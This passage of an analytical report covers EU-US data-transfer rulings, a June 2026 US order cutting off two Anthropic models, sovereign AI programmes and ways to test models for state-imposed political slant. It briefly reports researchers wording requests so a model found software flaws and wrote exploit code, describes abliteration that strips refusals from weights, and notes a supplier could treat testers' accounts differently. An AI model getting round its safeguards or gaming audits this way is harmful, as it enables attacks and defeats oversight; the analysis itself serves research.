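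Some of those changes had already happened. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan American watchdog, was meant to review how the new complaints system works. In January 2025 Trump fired its Democratic members, leaving it with one member, too few to make decisions. A judge ruled in May that two of the firings were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling while it considered the government's appeal. In November 2026, James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* was still urging the judges to side with the fired members.

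On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make under the framework. Schrems's campaign group counted 259 references to the FTC in the EU's decision and asked the European Commission to withdraw the agreement (noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026)). The group also pointed out that the review court is inside the Justice Department and depends on an executive order that Trump could change at any time.

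EU and US officials say the framework is safe. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission told a conference that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the agreement rather than government access to data. She is right about the FTC's role, but this does not answer the group's point about the review court. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice objected to an ombudsperson whom the executive could dismiss freely. The review court's judges have some protection against dismissal, but the president could remove it by changing the executive order.

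Section 702 has also become less settled. The privacy group EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) explained in June that surveillance could continue even if the law lapsed, because the special court had already approved it until March 2027. That court's ruling is still secret, although a US senator says it "found major compliance problems" (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). On 24 November, EPIC sued for its release.

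As of 19 November, the CJEU had not decided Latombe's appeal, and Schrems was preparing a new challenge. Schrems's route may suit these facts better than Latombe's. In Latombe's case, the General Court judged the framework on the law and facts of 2023, when the Commission adopted it. But the CJEU held in 2015 that judges examining a Commission decision of this kind must also consider what has happened since its adoption.

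### Whether Europeans stopped buying American cloud services

In August 2013, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud providers could lose $22 billion to $35 billion in sales over three years. He assumed they would lose 10% of their foreign market in the low case and 20% in the high case. He drew on an industry survey in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. The same month, James Staten of the research firm Forrester estimated that the loss could reach $180 billion, partly because he expected some American customers to leave as well.

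Instead, Amazon's worldwide cloud revenue rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $12 billion in 2016. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud market, estimated that European providers' share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stayed about level. By 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 70% of that market. European providers' revenue had roughly tripled since 2017, but the market had grown about twice as fast.

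These figures rule out a mass departure from American providers. Without the disclosures, though, American sales might have grown even faster. Synergy's comparison also starts four years after Snowden's disclosures, so it misses the period when the reaction was probably strongest. American companies also had larger budgets for data centres and offered more services, which could have outweighed a loss of trust.

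The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker came closer to isolating the effect in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They compared Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners before and after the disclosures of June 2013, using independent ratings of how sensitive each search term was. Searches for the most sensitive terms fell after the disclosures, and they fell more in countries friendly to the United States than in likely intelligence targets. Searches about health also fell.

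The study measured what people typed into Google, not whether they switched to a rival. But it shows that people can keep using a service while telling it less, a response that would not show up in market shares. Someone worried about an American chatbot might likewise keep using it for recipes but stop asking it about an illness.

Officials were also slow to act on their own doubts. In November 2013 the Commission described Safe Harbour as a "conduit" for passing Europeans' data to American intelligence agencies. But it left the agreement in place, noting that revoking it would harm companies on both sides of the Atlantic. The current framework has more than 3,700 participants, slightly more than Safe Harbour had in 2013.

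### What changed instead

The rulings changed how companies supplied American services more than whether Europeans bought them. After 2020 companies could still send data to America using standard contractual clauses, ready-made terms for protecting data abroad. Because a contract between two companies does not bind a government, the court required exporters to check the law of the receiving country, add safeguards where that law was too weak, and stop sending data if the safeguards were not enough.

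Much of this cost fell on European customers. A furniture maker in Ghent that used an American payroll service might have needed a lawyer's opinion on Section 702, even if it was happy with the service. Suppliers also faced penalties. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to send data under the clauses, and ordered it to suspend the transfers. The new framework arrived before that order took effect, so Facebook remained available in Europe.

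American providers also opened more data centres in Europe and promised to keep customers' data there. This reduces routine transfers, but the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, still allows American authorities to demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it.

Encryption offers stronger protection if only the customer holds the keys, because the provider can then hand over only scrambled data. This works well for backups and archives but much less well for a hosted AI model, which normally has to process questions in readable form. In its guidance on the 2020 ruling, the EU's data protection board similarly said it could find no effective technical safeguard for cloud services when the provider needs readable data and the foreign state's powers go too far.

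Some arrangements let a European company control access to customers' data. In November 2015, a month after the first ruling, Microsoft announced a German cloud that would give this role to a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary. It cost more than Microsoft's ordinary service and offered fewer features, and Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018. This suggests that few customers would pay more and accept fewer features for protection from American orders, although a better product might have sold well.

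Newer versions of this arrangement exist in France, where Orange and Capgemini run Microsoft's software through a joint company called Bleu, and Thales runs Google's through S3NS. Local control makes it harder for the US government to obtain the data, but the operators still need updates from Microsoft and Google, so some risk of access remains.

### Microsoft's testimony and the court's email

At a French Senate inquiry in June 2025, senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never give French public data on its servers to the US government without France's agreement. He said he could not. He added that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded, and that no such transfer had happened.

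His answer became a standard argument for European alternatives, although it revealed no new legal power. Since the CLOUD Act passed, any honest executive of an American company would have had to say much the same. His answer was influential because a supplier was publicly confirming what critics had argued for years.

A month earlier, the Associated Press had reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Trump had imposed sanctions on him in February over the court's investigation of Israel. Many people concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court on the US government's orders.

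Microsoft disputed this. It said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The statement doesn't make clear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him. Either way, a senior official in Europe lost his email because of an American sanctions order, while the court as a whole kept its service.

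The incident concerns the risk of losing access to a service, which the Schrems rulings do not address. Storing Khan's messages in a European data centre would not have helped him, because the supplier was under American control. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German package. One customer's departure hardly affects market shares, but for this customer the risk had become an actual loss of service.

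### Applying the court's test to model values

The Schrems rulings already cover personal data that Europeans type into American chatbots. Applying them to a model's answers would require a new legal theory, because the court has never considered whether a foreign state may alter those answers. The questions the court asked about personal data can still be adapted to model answers.

| The court's question | Personal data in 2020 | A version for model values |
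|---|---|---|
| What can the state do? | Make companies hand over foreigners' communications | Make a company change the training, instructions or filters of a model that foreigners use |
| Does the law limit this power? | Section 702 set no clear limits to protect foreigners | A statute would name the permitted purposes, such as blocking help with weapons, and rule out changes to political answers |
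| Can a foreigner go to court? | The ombudsperson was neither independent nor able to bind the agencies | A foreign user could ask an independent tribunal to examine an order and reverse it |

Under this test, a pupil in Manila who suspected that a model had adopted its home state's claim to a reef would only have to show that the state had a broad power to order this and that she had no remedy. She would not have to prove that the state had used the power. The tribunal would need to see secret orders and the company's training records, because she could not obtain either herself.

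China's content rules would probably fail the Schrems test, because they set no clear limits and nobody, including foreigners, can challenge them. But they affect users abroad only indirectly, and a court would have to decide whether that indirect effect counts. That question did not arise with Section 702, which explicitly targets foreigners.

The American case is harder, because the July 2025 order covers only federal purchases. A test of legal powers could therefore find no US government influence over a company's main model even if the company had changed that model to win federal contracts, and it would miss informal pressure altogether. A supplier's promise to resist state orders would not settle the matter either, because, like the contractual clauses in Schrems II, it would not bind the government.

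The analogy also fails because a model has no untouched version to protect. A letter is private until somebody reads it, so a court can recognise interference without judging what the letter says. But every model already has values that its developer chose, so a tribunal would have to compare the version the state influenced with the one the company would otherwise have sold. The EU's charter of rights protects the freedom to receive information without interference by public authority, but it gives nobody a right to a particular developer's opinions.

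Governments also have good reasons to change models. A state might order a company to stop its model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, which would benefit foreigners too. The EU regulates AI models itself, so it could hardly treat all such orders as violations. It would have to decide which purposes are acceptable, and countries disagree about that far more than they do about reading private letters.

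Evidence is also easier to get about a model than about surveillance. Schrems could not test whether the NSA had read his messages, which is a strong reason not to demand proof that it had. A court could examine a model's answers, so it would have less reason to rely on a foreign government's legal powers alone, although it could miss a change that appeared only in certain conversations.

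## The June 2026 cutoff of Claude models and the growth of sovereign AI

The Schrems cases concern the US government's power to obtain foreigners' data. In June 2026 the government used a different power, its control over exports, to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

### The order and the reasons for it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

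On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that a US official told Bloomberg had come from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security and required the company to suspend both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as, "by several accounts", the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips or other hardware.

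The letter did not describe the security concern in detail, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors. The researchers had found a way to word requests so that Fable identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government had some reason to worry, because Anthropic itself says that Mythos can find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept Fable's users from the same abilities.

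Anthropic replied that the technique revealed nothing special. It said that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the order kept little from foreign hackers. Anthropic had an interest in restoring access to its product, but the government's letter contained no technical evidence against these results. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but argued that it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

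### What changed before access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access to Fable the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models before release, prompt warnings of serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's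 Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

None of this altered the models' values. Anthropic describes a separate filter and new cooperation with the government, but does not mention retraining the models. A user in Lyon who asked Fable about immigration in early June and again in July had no reason to expect a different opinion. The order is therefore evidence that the US government can disrupt foreign users' access to the models. The government also prompted the filter, which slightly changed what the service would do for foreign users, but that change concerned hacking. Early access to future models could give officials chances to request other changes, though nothing suggests that they have done so.

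The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Speeches, decisions and contracts

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the order. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *Western fears over Trump's AI 'kill switch' become reality at G7* that Western allies arrived "unsettled". Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that American rules could cut off their projects arbitrarily. The European Commission said the episode was another reason for Europe to gain more control over its technology, according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*. Users in Britain lost access even though the government's AI Security Institute had helped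 test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

Governments responded more cautiously. The Next Web reported that EU leaders did not intend to confront Trump over the order at the summit. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners (2026) recounts in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the EU's negotiator had asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models but did not get it.

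South Korea also kept working with Anthropic. On 18 June, with Fable still offline, the company opened an office in Seoul and signed an agreement with the science ministry on AI safety and cybersecurity. It also announced deals with Naver, Samsung SDS and other Korean firms, according to Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark*. Both sides had probably prepared these agreements long before the order, but the Korean side did not pull out. In India, a burst of new government AI projects followed a February summit in Delhi, four months before the cutoff.

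The French contracts that commentators linked to the order also originated before it. France had pledged to give every civil servant an assistant powered by Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, and Mistral had signed a five-year deal to supply AI for French nuclear operations. The Next Web listed both within a week of the order, too soon for the cutoff to have caused them.

Mistral later raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics. It had already been in talks to raise about that much in mid-June. The cutoff may have helped it close the deal, but investors were betting on future customers, so the deal is not evidence that any had already switched.

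### Whether customers switched

The best available traffic figures again come from OpenRouter. A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), compiled its weekly data for June. The last column below multiplies the total by Anthropic's share.

| Week in June 2026 | Fable 5 | All tokens (trillions) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | Not yet released | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
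| 9–15 | Available for three days | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
| 16–22 | Offline | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| 23–29 | Offline | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

According to the post, Anthropic lost business mainly to GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. But the post's comparison starts from the week of Fable's launch, when interest in Anthropic was unusually high. From the week before the launch to the end of June, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and its traffic grew by about a fifth.

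The post also overstates GLM's gain. It puts the GLM family at 0% before 16 June, but its daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 processing about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2% of the total. GLM's share therefore rose by about five points, not the 6.7 reported. A new model at a tenth of Fable's price would have attracted developers even without the cutoff. DeepSeek and Google also lost share over the same period, although no government had cut off their models.

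Developers were moving to cheaper Chinese models before the order. The four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the cutoff came from Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2026).

These data do not separate foreign customers from Americans, who also lost Fable, and they end two days before it returned. Later figures suggest that many customers came back or had never left. In November, a Claude model still led OpenRouter in spending on coding. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Growth that fast could hide losses abroad. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). A much lower share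 for the second half of 2026 would be a warning sign, although faster growth at home could also lower it.

Before the cutoff, Mistral's annualised revenue had risen from $20 million to more than $400 million in a year, according to The Decoder, which credits Europe's wish for digital independence. The funding announcement mentions more than 125 large corporate customers, compared with more than 100 earlier, but gives no revenue, so it is impossible to tell whether growth sped up after June.

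The cutoff was also a mild test of customer loyalty. Forrester, a research firm cited in *Quantitative Analysis*, expected limited losses because Fable had been available for only three days and few companies had built it into their systems. A bank that lost a model it had used for a year would suffer far more harm.

Many customers probably arranged a second supplier in response. One analyst quoted in the same post expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning developers would send some work to GLM-5.2 and keep their other models. That is the sensible response to the risk of losing access, and it barely changes market shares until the next cutoff.

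### How much sovereign AI there was before the order

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, tracks sovereign AI projects in countries other than the United States and China. To qualify, a project needs government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests, and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data.

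CNAS knew of one sovereign AI project in January 2023 and had counted 184, in 67 countries, by the end of June 2026 (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Governments launched 51 of them in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. The order came less than three weeks before the count ended, so it cannot explain this growth. Figures for the second half of 2026 will give the first indication of whether the order sped up the growth.

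Funding for sovereign AI is much more concentrated in a few countries than the projects are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the ten biggest spenders account for about 90%, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. These totals combine announced plans with money already spent, so they overstate what exists. Project budgets also vary widely. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion, while a shared computing centre for African researchers in Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million.

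Five programmes show how much the label covers. All of them began before June 2026.

| Programme | Start | Public money | Result so far | Foreign parts | Stated motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 1HealthAI, a health computing centre in Spain | October 2025 | $97.1 million in total | Still in development | Chips not specified | Technological independence |
| South Korea: A.X K1 | December 2025 | Grants of undisclosed size; SK Telecom bought the chips | Open-weight model with 519 billion parameters | Nvidia chips | Less reliance on foreign models; Korean language and culture |
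| India: IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | About $1.25 billion over five years | Models including Sarvam and Param2 | Mostly Nvidia chips | Self-reliance and AI for Indian languages |
| Switzerland: Apertus | September 2025 | Public research funds and supercomputer time | Open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters | Nvidia chips | A transparent public alternative |
| UAE: Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | November 2025 | $3.54 billion | Cloud service, no model | Oracle's cloud, Nvidia chips, Deloitte as contractor | Keeping government data in the emirate |

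Abu Dhabi has the largest budget of the five but remains heavily dependent on American companies. Its data stays in the emirate, but an order to Oracle could interrupt the service, much as the order to Anthropic did. South Korea faces a slower risk, because new American export controls would make it harder to train the next version of its model. The American government cannot switch off a model that runs on Korean computers, and chips already installed keep working.

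More than three-fifths of sovereign AI projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have at least one American partner. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. As CNAS points out, a country that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies still depends on other American technology, such as chips. France's government lists the Adastra supercomputer among the machines that strengthen its "strategic autonomy", but Adastra's new section runs on AMD chips in a system built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, both American companies.

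Home-built models are also lower in quality. About two-thirds of those trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A smaller model can still be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version translates them better than Llama Scout, from the American company Meta.

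### What drives the programmes

The workshop described in Stanford FSI's memo concluded that concerns about dependence and local fit drive most of the demand for sovereign AI. Few governments expect to become self-sufficient. Most want assured access to foreign models and a domestic fallback. The workshop took place on 17 June, five days after the order, so heightened concern about dependence on Washington may have influenced its conclusion. But the first edition of the CNAS index, published in April before the order, also lists autonomy as a motive, alongside security, economic growth and culture.

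The projects governments fund offer a partial check on their stated motives. A government that feared a cutoff or a leak of its data would want computers at home, while one that feared foreign influence over answers would need control of a model's training. Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects and models 32%. Only about 40% of the model projects, or roughly one in eight of all projects, train from scratch. CNAS says more countries are doing so because they worry about losing access to foreign suppliers. Training also needs computers, so some infrastructure spending may serve both purposes.

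Most of the other model projects adapt a foreign open-weight model. Of the 25 that name their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. Governments or developers in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE have used Alibaba's Qwen. The Ugandan chatbot that repeated Beijing's narratives shows the risk of this choice. A government mainly worried about foreign political values would avoid such a model or retrain it heavily.

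European projects don't always build on European models either. According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, six of the projects on CNAS's list used Mistral's models, but none started doing so in the year after Poland's PLLuM in February 2025. Interest in European AI was especially strong that year.

There is also evidence that values matter. The developers of South Korea's A.X K1 wanted it to have a deep grasp of Korean language and culture, and many smaller countries have similar aims. But a model may handle Korean history badly because it learned from too little Korean text, without any foreign government's involvement. The wish for cultural fit is therefore clearer evidence of dissatisfaction with foreign developers' choices than of fear of a foreign state.

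Taiwan's motive is closer to the second kind. Its government began funding a model called TAIDE in 2023, partly to offer an alternative to Chinese chatbots that repeat Beijing's claims. The developers of TildeOpen, who filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training data, had a similar concern. In both cases the threat came from a hostile neighbour, and Taiwan was willing to build early versions of TAIDE on Llama, an American model.

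Building a model at home does not by itself protect it from foreign influence. Estonian researchers ranked Mistral's top model around 47th of 60 at filtering out Russian disinformation, according to The Next Web. A national model also gives the country's own government the same influence over answers that citizens may have feared from a foreign government.

### The charge of industrial subsidy

Critics say that governments use sovereignty as a pretext for subsidising local companies. Truth on the Market's *Digital Sovereignty* (2025) argues that taxpayers would pay to "reinvent services already available at competitive prices". ITIF's *The Sane Insanity of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) adds that such policies raise costs and distort investment while providing little security. ITIF, a Washington think tank whose donors include large American technology companies, would prefer technical security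 standards to rules about a supplier's nationality. CEPA estimates that decoupling from American and Asian technology would cost Europe €3 trillion to €5 trillion. That estimate covers far more than AI, and few governments propose decoupling to that extent.

The critics are right that governments hope to help domestic industry. France, where Mistral is based, is the strongest advocate of a "Buy European" policy, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The path to digital autonomy*. "Sovereignty" is also a loose term. Caffarra (2026), in *The 'Sovereignty' Narratives That Don't Help Europe*, complains of "sovereignty overload", with people attaching the word to whatever policy they already favoured.

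Still, "cover" is misleading when governments openly list jobs and investment among their aims. Much of the spending also goes to Nvidia, Oracle and other American suppliers, which makes it an odd way to subsidise local firms. South Korea's model for shipbuilders fits the charge better because it supports an industry in which the country already competes.

One fair way to judge a sovereign AI project is by which services it would keep running during a cutoff. A domestic model that could take over a tax office's paperwork within a day has security value even if it costs more than Claude. A grant to a company whose product depends on an American cloud has much less security value, even if it creates jobs.

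### Would Washington cut off its allies on purpose?

Nick Reiners, writing for CEPA in October 2026, thinks Europe has misread the June order. He calls it a "kneejerk response" to an alleged security flaw and says officials used export controls because they had no other tool. If Washington wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could do so without ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving customers.

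The details of the order support him. It disrupted American customers as well as foreign ones, applied to only two models, and ended within three weeks. Nothing published suggests the government wanted anything from Europe in return for lifting it.

But a cutoff does the same damage to a customer whether American officials meant to punish its country or simply panicked. If a company loses $20,000 for each day without its AI model, an 18-day cutoff would cost it $360,000. A standby model costing $36,000 a year would then be worth having if the yearly chance of such a cutoff exceeded 10%. If Reiners is right, a deliberate cutoff is less likely than it seemed, but another hasty one is not much less likely. He also notes that American controls on leading models have tightened since June.

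Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so the government could block foreigners in June only by having the models withdrawn in the United States too. That may have given foreign users some protection. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let Americans keep using the models during another order, which would make it easier for Washington to cut off everyone else.

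The US State Department opposes digital sovereignty for a different reason. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who designed Pax Silica, argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that dozens of countries building the same technology would end in "synchronized mediocrity". Each would spend billions on a product too small to compete, and American companies would have moved on by the time it was ready. He says a country should instead invent something new and build on its partners' technology. His example is 5G, where the United States had no major maker of network equipment, so it bought from trusted allies and concentrated on cloud services, software and AI.

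Helberg has a point about duplication, since most national models lag far behind the best. But Reiners observes that Helberg never addresses why Europeans want sovereignty. The 5G example works only if the trusted supplier stays reliable, and the June order made Europeans doubt that. The United States also distinguished between foreign suppliers, spending billions of dollars to remove Huawei's equipment from its own networks.

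Profit is also the wrong measure for sovereign AI built as a fallback, just as a hospital doesn't expect its emergency generator to compete with a power station. CNAS, which wants American technology to do well abroad, says that no country will accept full dependence on that technology, "not even America's closest allies". It advises Washington to make access more predictable, which would address the fear of being cut off, which Helberg leaves out.

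## How a supplier can show that a government has not altered its model

More predictable access would ease the fear of a cutoff, but a foreign customer would still not know whether the supplier's government had changed the model's answers. To reassure the customer, a supplier has to show that the answers have no political slant and that no government asked for one. Customers can test the answers for slant, but it is much harder to establish that no government asked for a change, because it could have ordered one that no tester thought to look for.

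### Running a model locally

A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers faces little remaining risk over data or access, and its technicians can confirm that no text leaves the building. *How to Achieve Independence, Privacy, and Trust in the Adoption of AI* (Hermansen, 2025) describes a survey of just over 200 people in the open-source software community. More than 70% wanted to protect sensitive data and avoid systems they could not see into. Nine in ten called open source essential, which is to be expected because they work with it.

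Running a model locally does not remove the values it was trained with. China Media Project (2025) ran Bespoke-Stratos-32B, a model that a Californian company trained from DeepSeek's R1, on a local machine. The model's answer to a question about Taiwan recommended an open mind but also stated that the island was "an integral part of Chinese territory".

Moving a model to an American host has the same limit. Nvidia offered businesses R1 on its own software for $4,500 per chip per year, promising better security and data privacy. China Media Project tried the service and found no sign that Nvidia had retrained the model. Nvidia held that developers who use its software are responsible for adapting it. Its customers could therefore reduce their data exposure but still receive answers that gave Beijing's position on Taiwan.

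### Retraining a model to remove a slant

Retraining addresses behaviour exposure directly. The best-known attempt is R1 1776, a version of R1 that Perplexity released in February 2025. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and built 40,000 training prompts around them in several languages. The model's download page, *R1 1776*, describes a test with more than 1,000 examples, in which human and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. Perplexity calls the model fully "uncensored" and says it reasons as well as the original.

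Independent tests gave mixed results. The retrained model censored none of its answers to the 10,030 prompts that Naseh and colleagues had collected, but those prompts were in English. In March 2025, China Media Project found that the English answers had become more nuanced while the Chinese ones had hardly changed. In Chinese, the model still said that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times" and praised the government's record in Xinjiang. China Media Project gave examples but no count, so it is unclear how much of the slant remained.

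Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found one possible reason. Companies often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. The researchers compared full and compressed copies of a smaller R1 1776 model. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, including human rights and the Chinese political system, none of which the full copy refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full version but was serving customers the compressed one.

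Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April, five weeks after China Media Project published its test, so China Media Project may have been using the compressed model. But compression would not explain why only the Chinese answers stayed slanted, since Rager and colleagues found the difference between the compressed and full copies in both languages. Their test also looked for refusals rather than slant, so the full copy could have passed it and still given slanted answers. A supplier that advertises a retrained model should at least have outsiders test the exact version it sells.

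Users also make an edit that takes less compute, known as abliteration. They find the pattern in a model's internal numbers that accompanies refusals and remove it from the weights. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested a Qwen model before and after this edit. The edit removed every refusal about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but the model still agreed that Taiwan was part of the People's Republic of China, in English and in both simplified and traditional Chinese.

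A four-sentence system prompt worked much better. It brought the edited model to between +0.93 and +0.97 on Ko's scale, where −1 means consistent agreement with Beijing's position and +1 with Taiwan's constitutional position. Anyone who runs the model locally could add such a prompt, but a score near +1 is not neutral, and whoever corrects a model chooses which position to move it towards. Ko tested heavily compressed copies, so the full models might behave differently.

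### Testing from outside

Outsiders can test both hosted and downloaded models. Their tests can reveal a customer's exposure to state influence through the model's behaviour, but not who reads the customer's data or whether the service will still be available next month.

Testers have to cover more than English. Ko also tested Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. When asked in the simplified characters used in mainland China whether Taiwan was part of the People's Republic, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91. The probability fell to 0.06 for the same sentence in Taiwan's traditional characters, and to 0.03 in English. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced no such gap. Nvidia acknowledges that it tested the model for bias only in English.

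The languages of countries with little press freedom deserve the most attention. Across 38 countries, Messing found that the less press freedom a country had, the more favourable models tended to be to its government in the local language than in English (a correlation of −0.89).

The number of prompts matters too. Suppose a slant appears in 1 of every 1,000 answers on a subject. Each random prompt about that subject has a 0.999 chance of missing it, so the chance that *n* prompts all miss it is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times:

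chance of missing the slant = 0.999^*n*

If a slant appears in 1 in 1,000 responses, testers who run 3,000 prompts have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they see nothing, they can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but they cannot conclude that it is zero.

Testing one subject in five languages and across four releases a year would take 60,000 prompts, or twice as many if the judges recognised only half of the slanted answers. The prompts also have to be about the subject. If 1% of everyday questions were about Taiwan, a random sample would need about 300,000 questions to give the same 95% chance.

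Comparing versions takes similar effort. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in slanted answers from 1% to 2% after an update, testers would need about 2,300 prompts for each version. They would also need answers from the old version, so they would have to start collecting answers before anyone suspects a change.

These numbers apply only to subjects that someone tests. Three thousand prompts about Taiwan would not reveal a slant confined to a fishing treaty. Rager and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having a program search for refused subjects instead of using a fixed list. The program still missed about one in six refused subjects when they tried it on a model whose refusal training was public.

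The supplier of a hosted model could also recognise a tester's account and treat it differently. Testers can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts. Even then, as Lin points out, outsiders cannot tell whether an answer from a closed model reflects its training or a separate filter.

### Comparing two models' internals

Researchers who have a model's weights can study the calculations behind its answers. As a model reads text, it produces long lists of numbers. Some patterns in those numbers, which researchers call features, tend to appear with particular subjects or ways of answering.

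Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for features that one model has and another lacks. They ran the same text through Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and trained a third program to reconstruct both models' internal activations from a large set of features. They reserved some of these features for each model alone. An AI model then described the features and flagged any that seemed worth checking.

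One feature found only in Qwen seemed to control agreement with the Chinese government. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Qwen produced propaganda, and when they weakened it, Qwen gave a more truthful answer.

They then adjusted the feature by different amounts on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers from 1 to 5 for agreement with Communist Party narratives. Agreement rose as they strengthened the feature and fell as they weakened it, and the answers stayed coherent. The same adjustment had almost no effect on Llama. In a second comparison, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a similar feature in a small DeepSeek model. DeepSeek had built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

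The experiment is good evidence that the feature affects Qwen's political answers, because changing the feature changed the answers. It does not show who put the feature there, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether it came from deliberate training or from the training data. In Llama, they found a feature that made the model produce claims of American superiority when they strengthened it. Ordinary American web text could explain that feature without any order from the US government, and text shaped by Chinese state media could have had a similar effect on Qwen.

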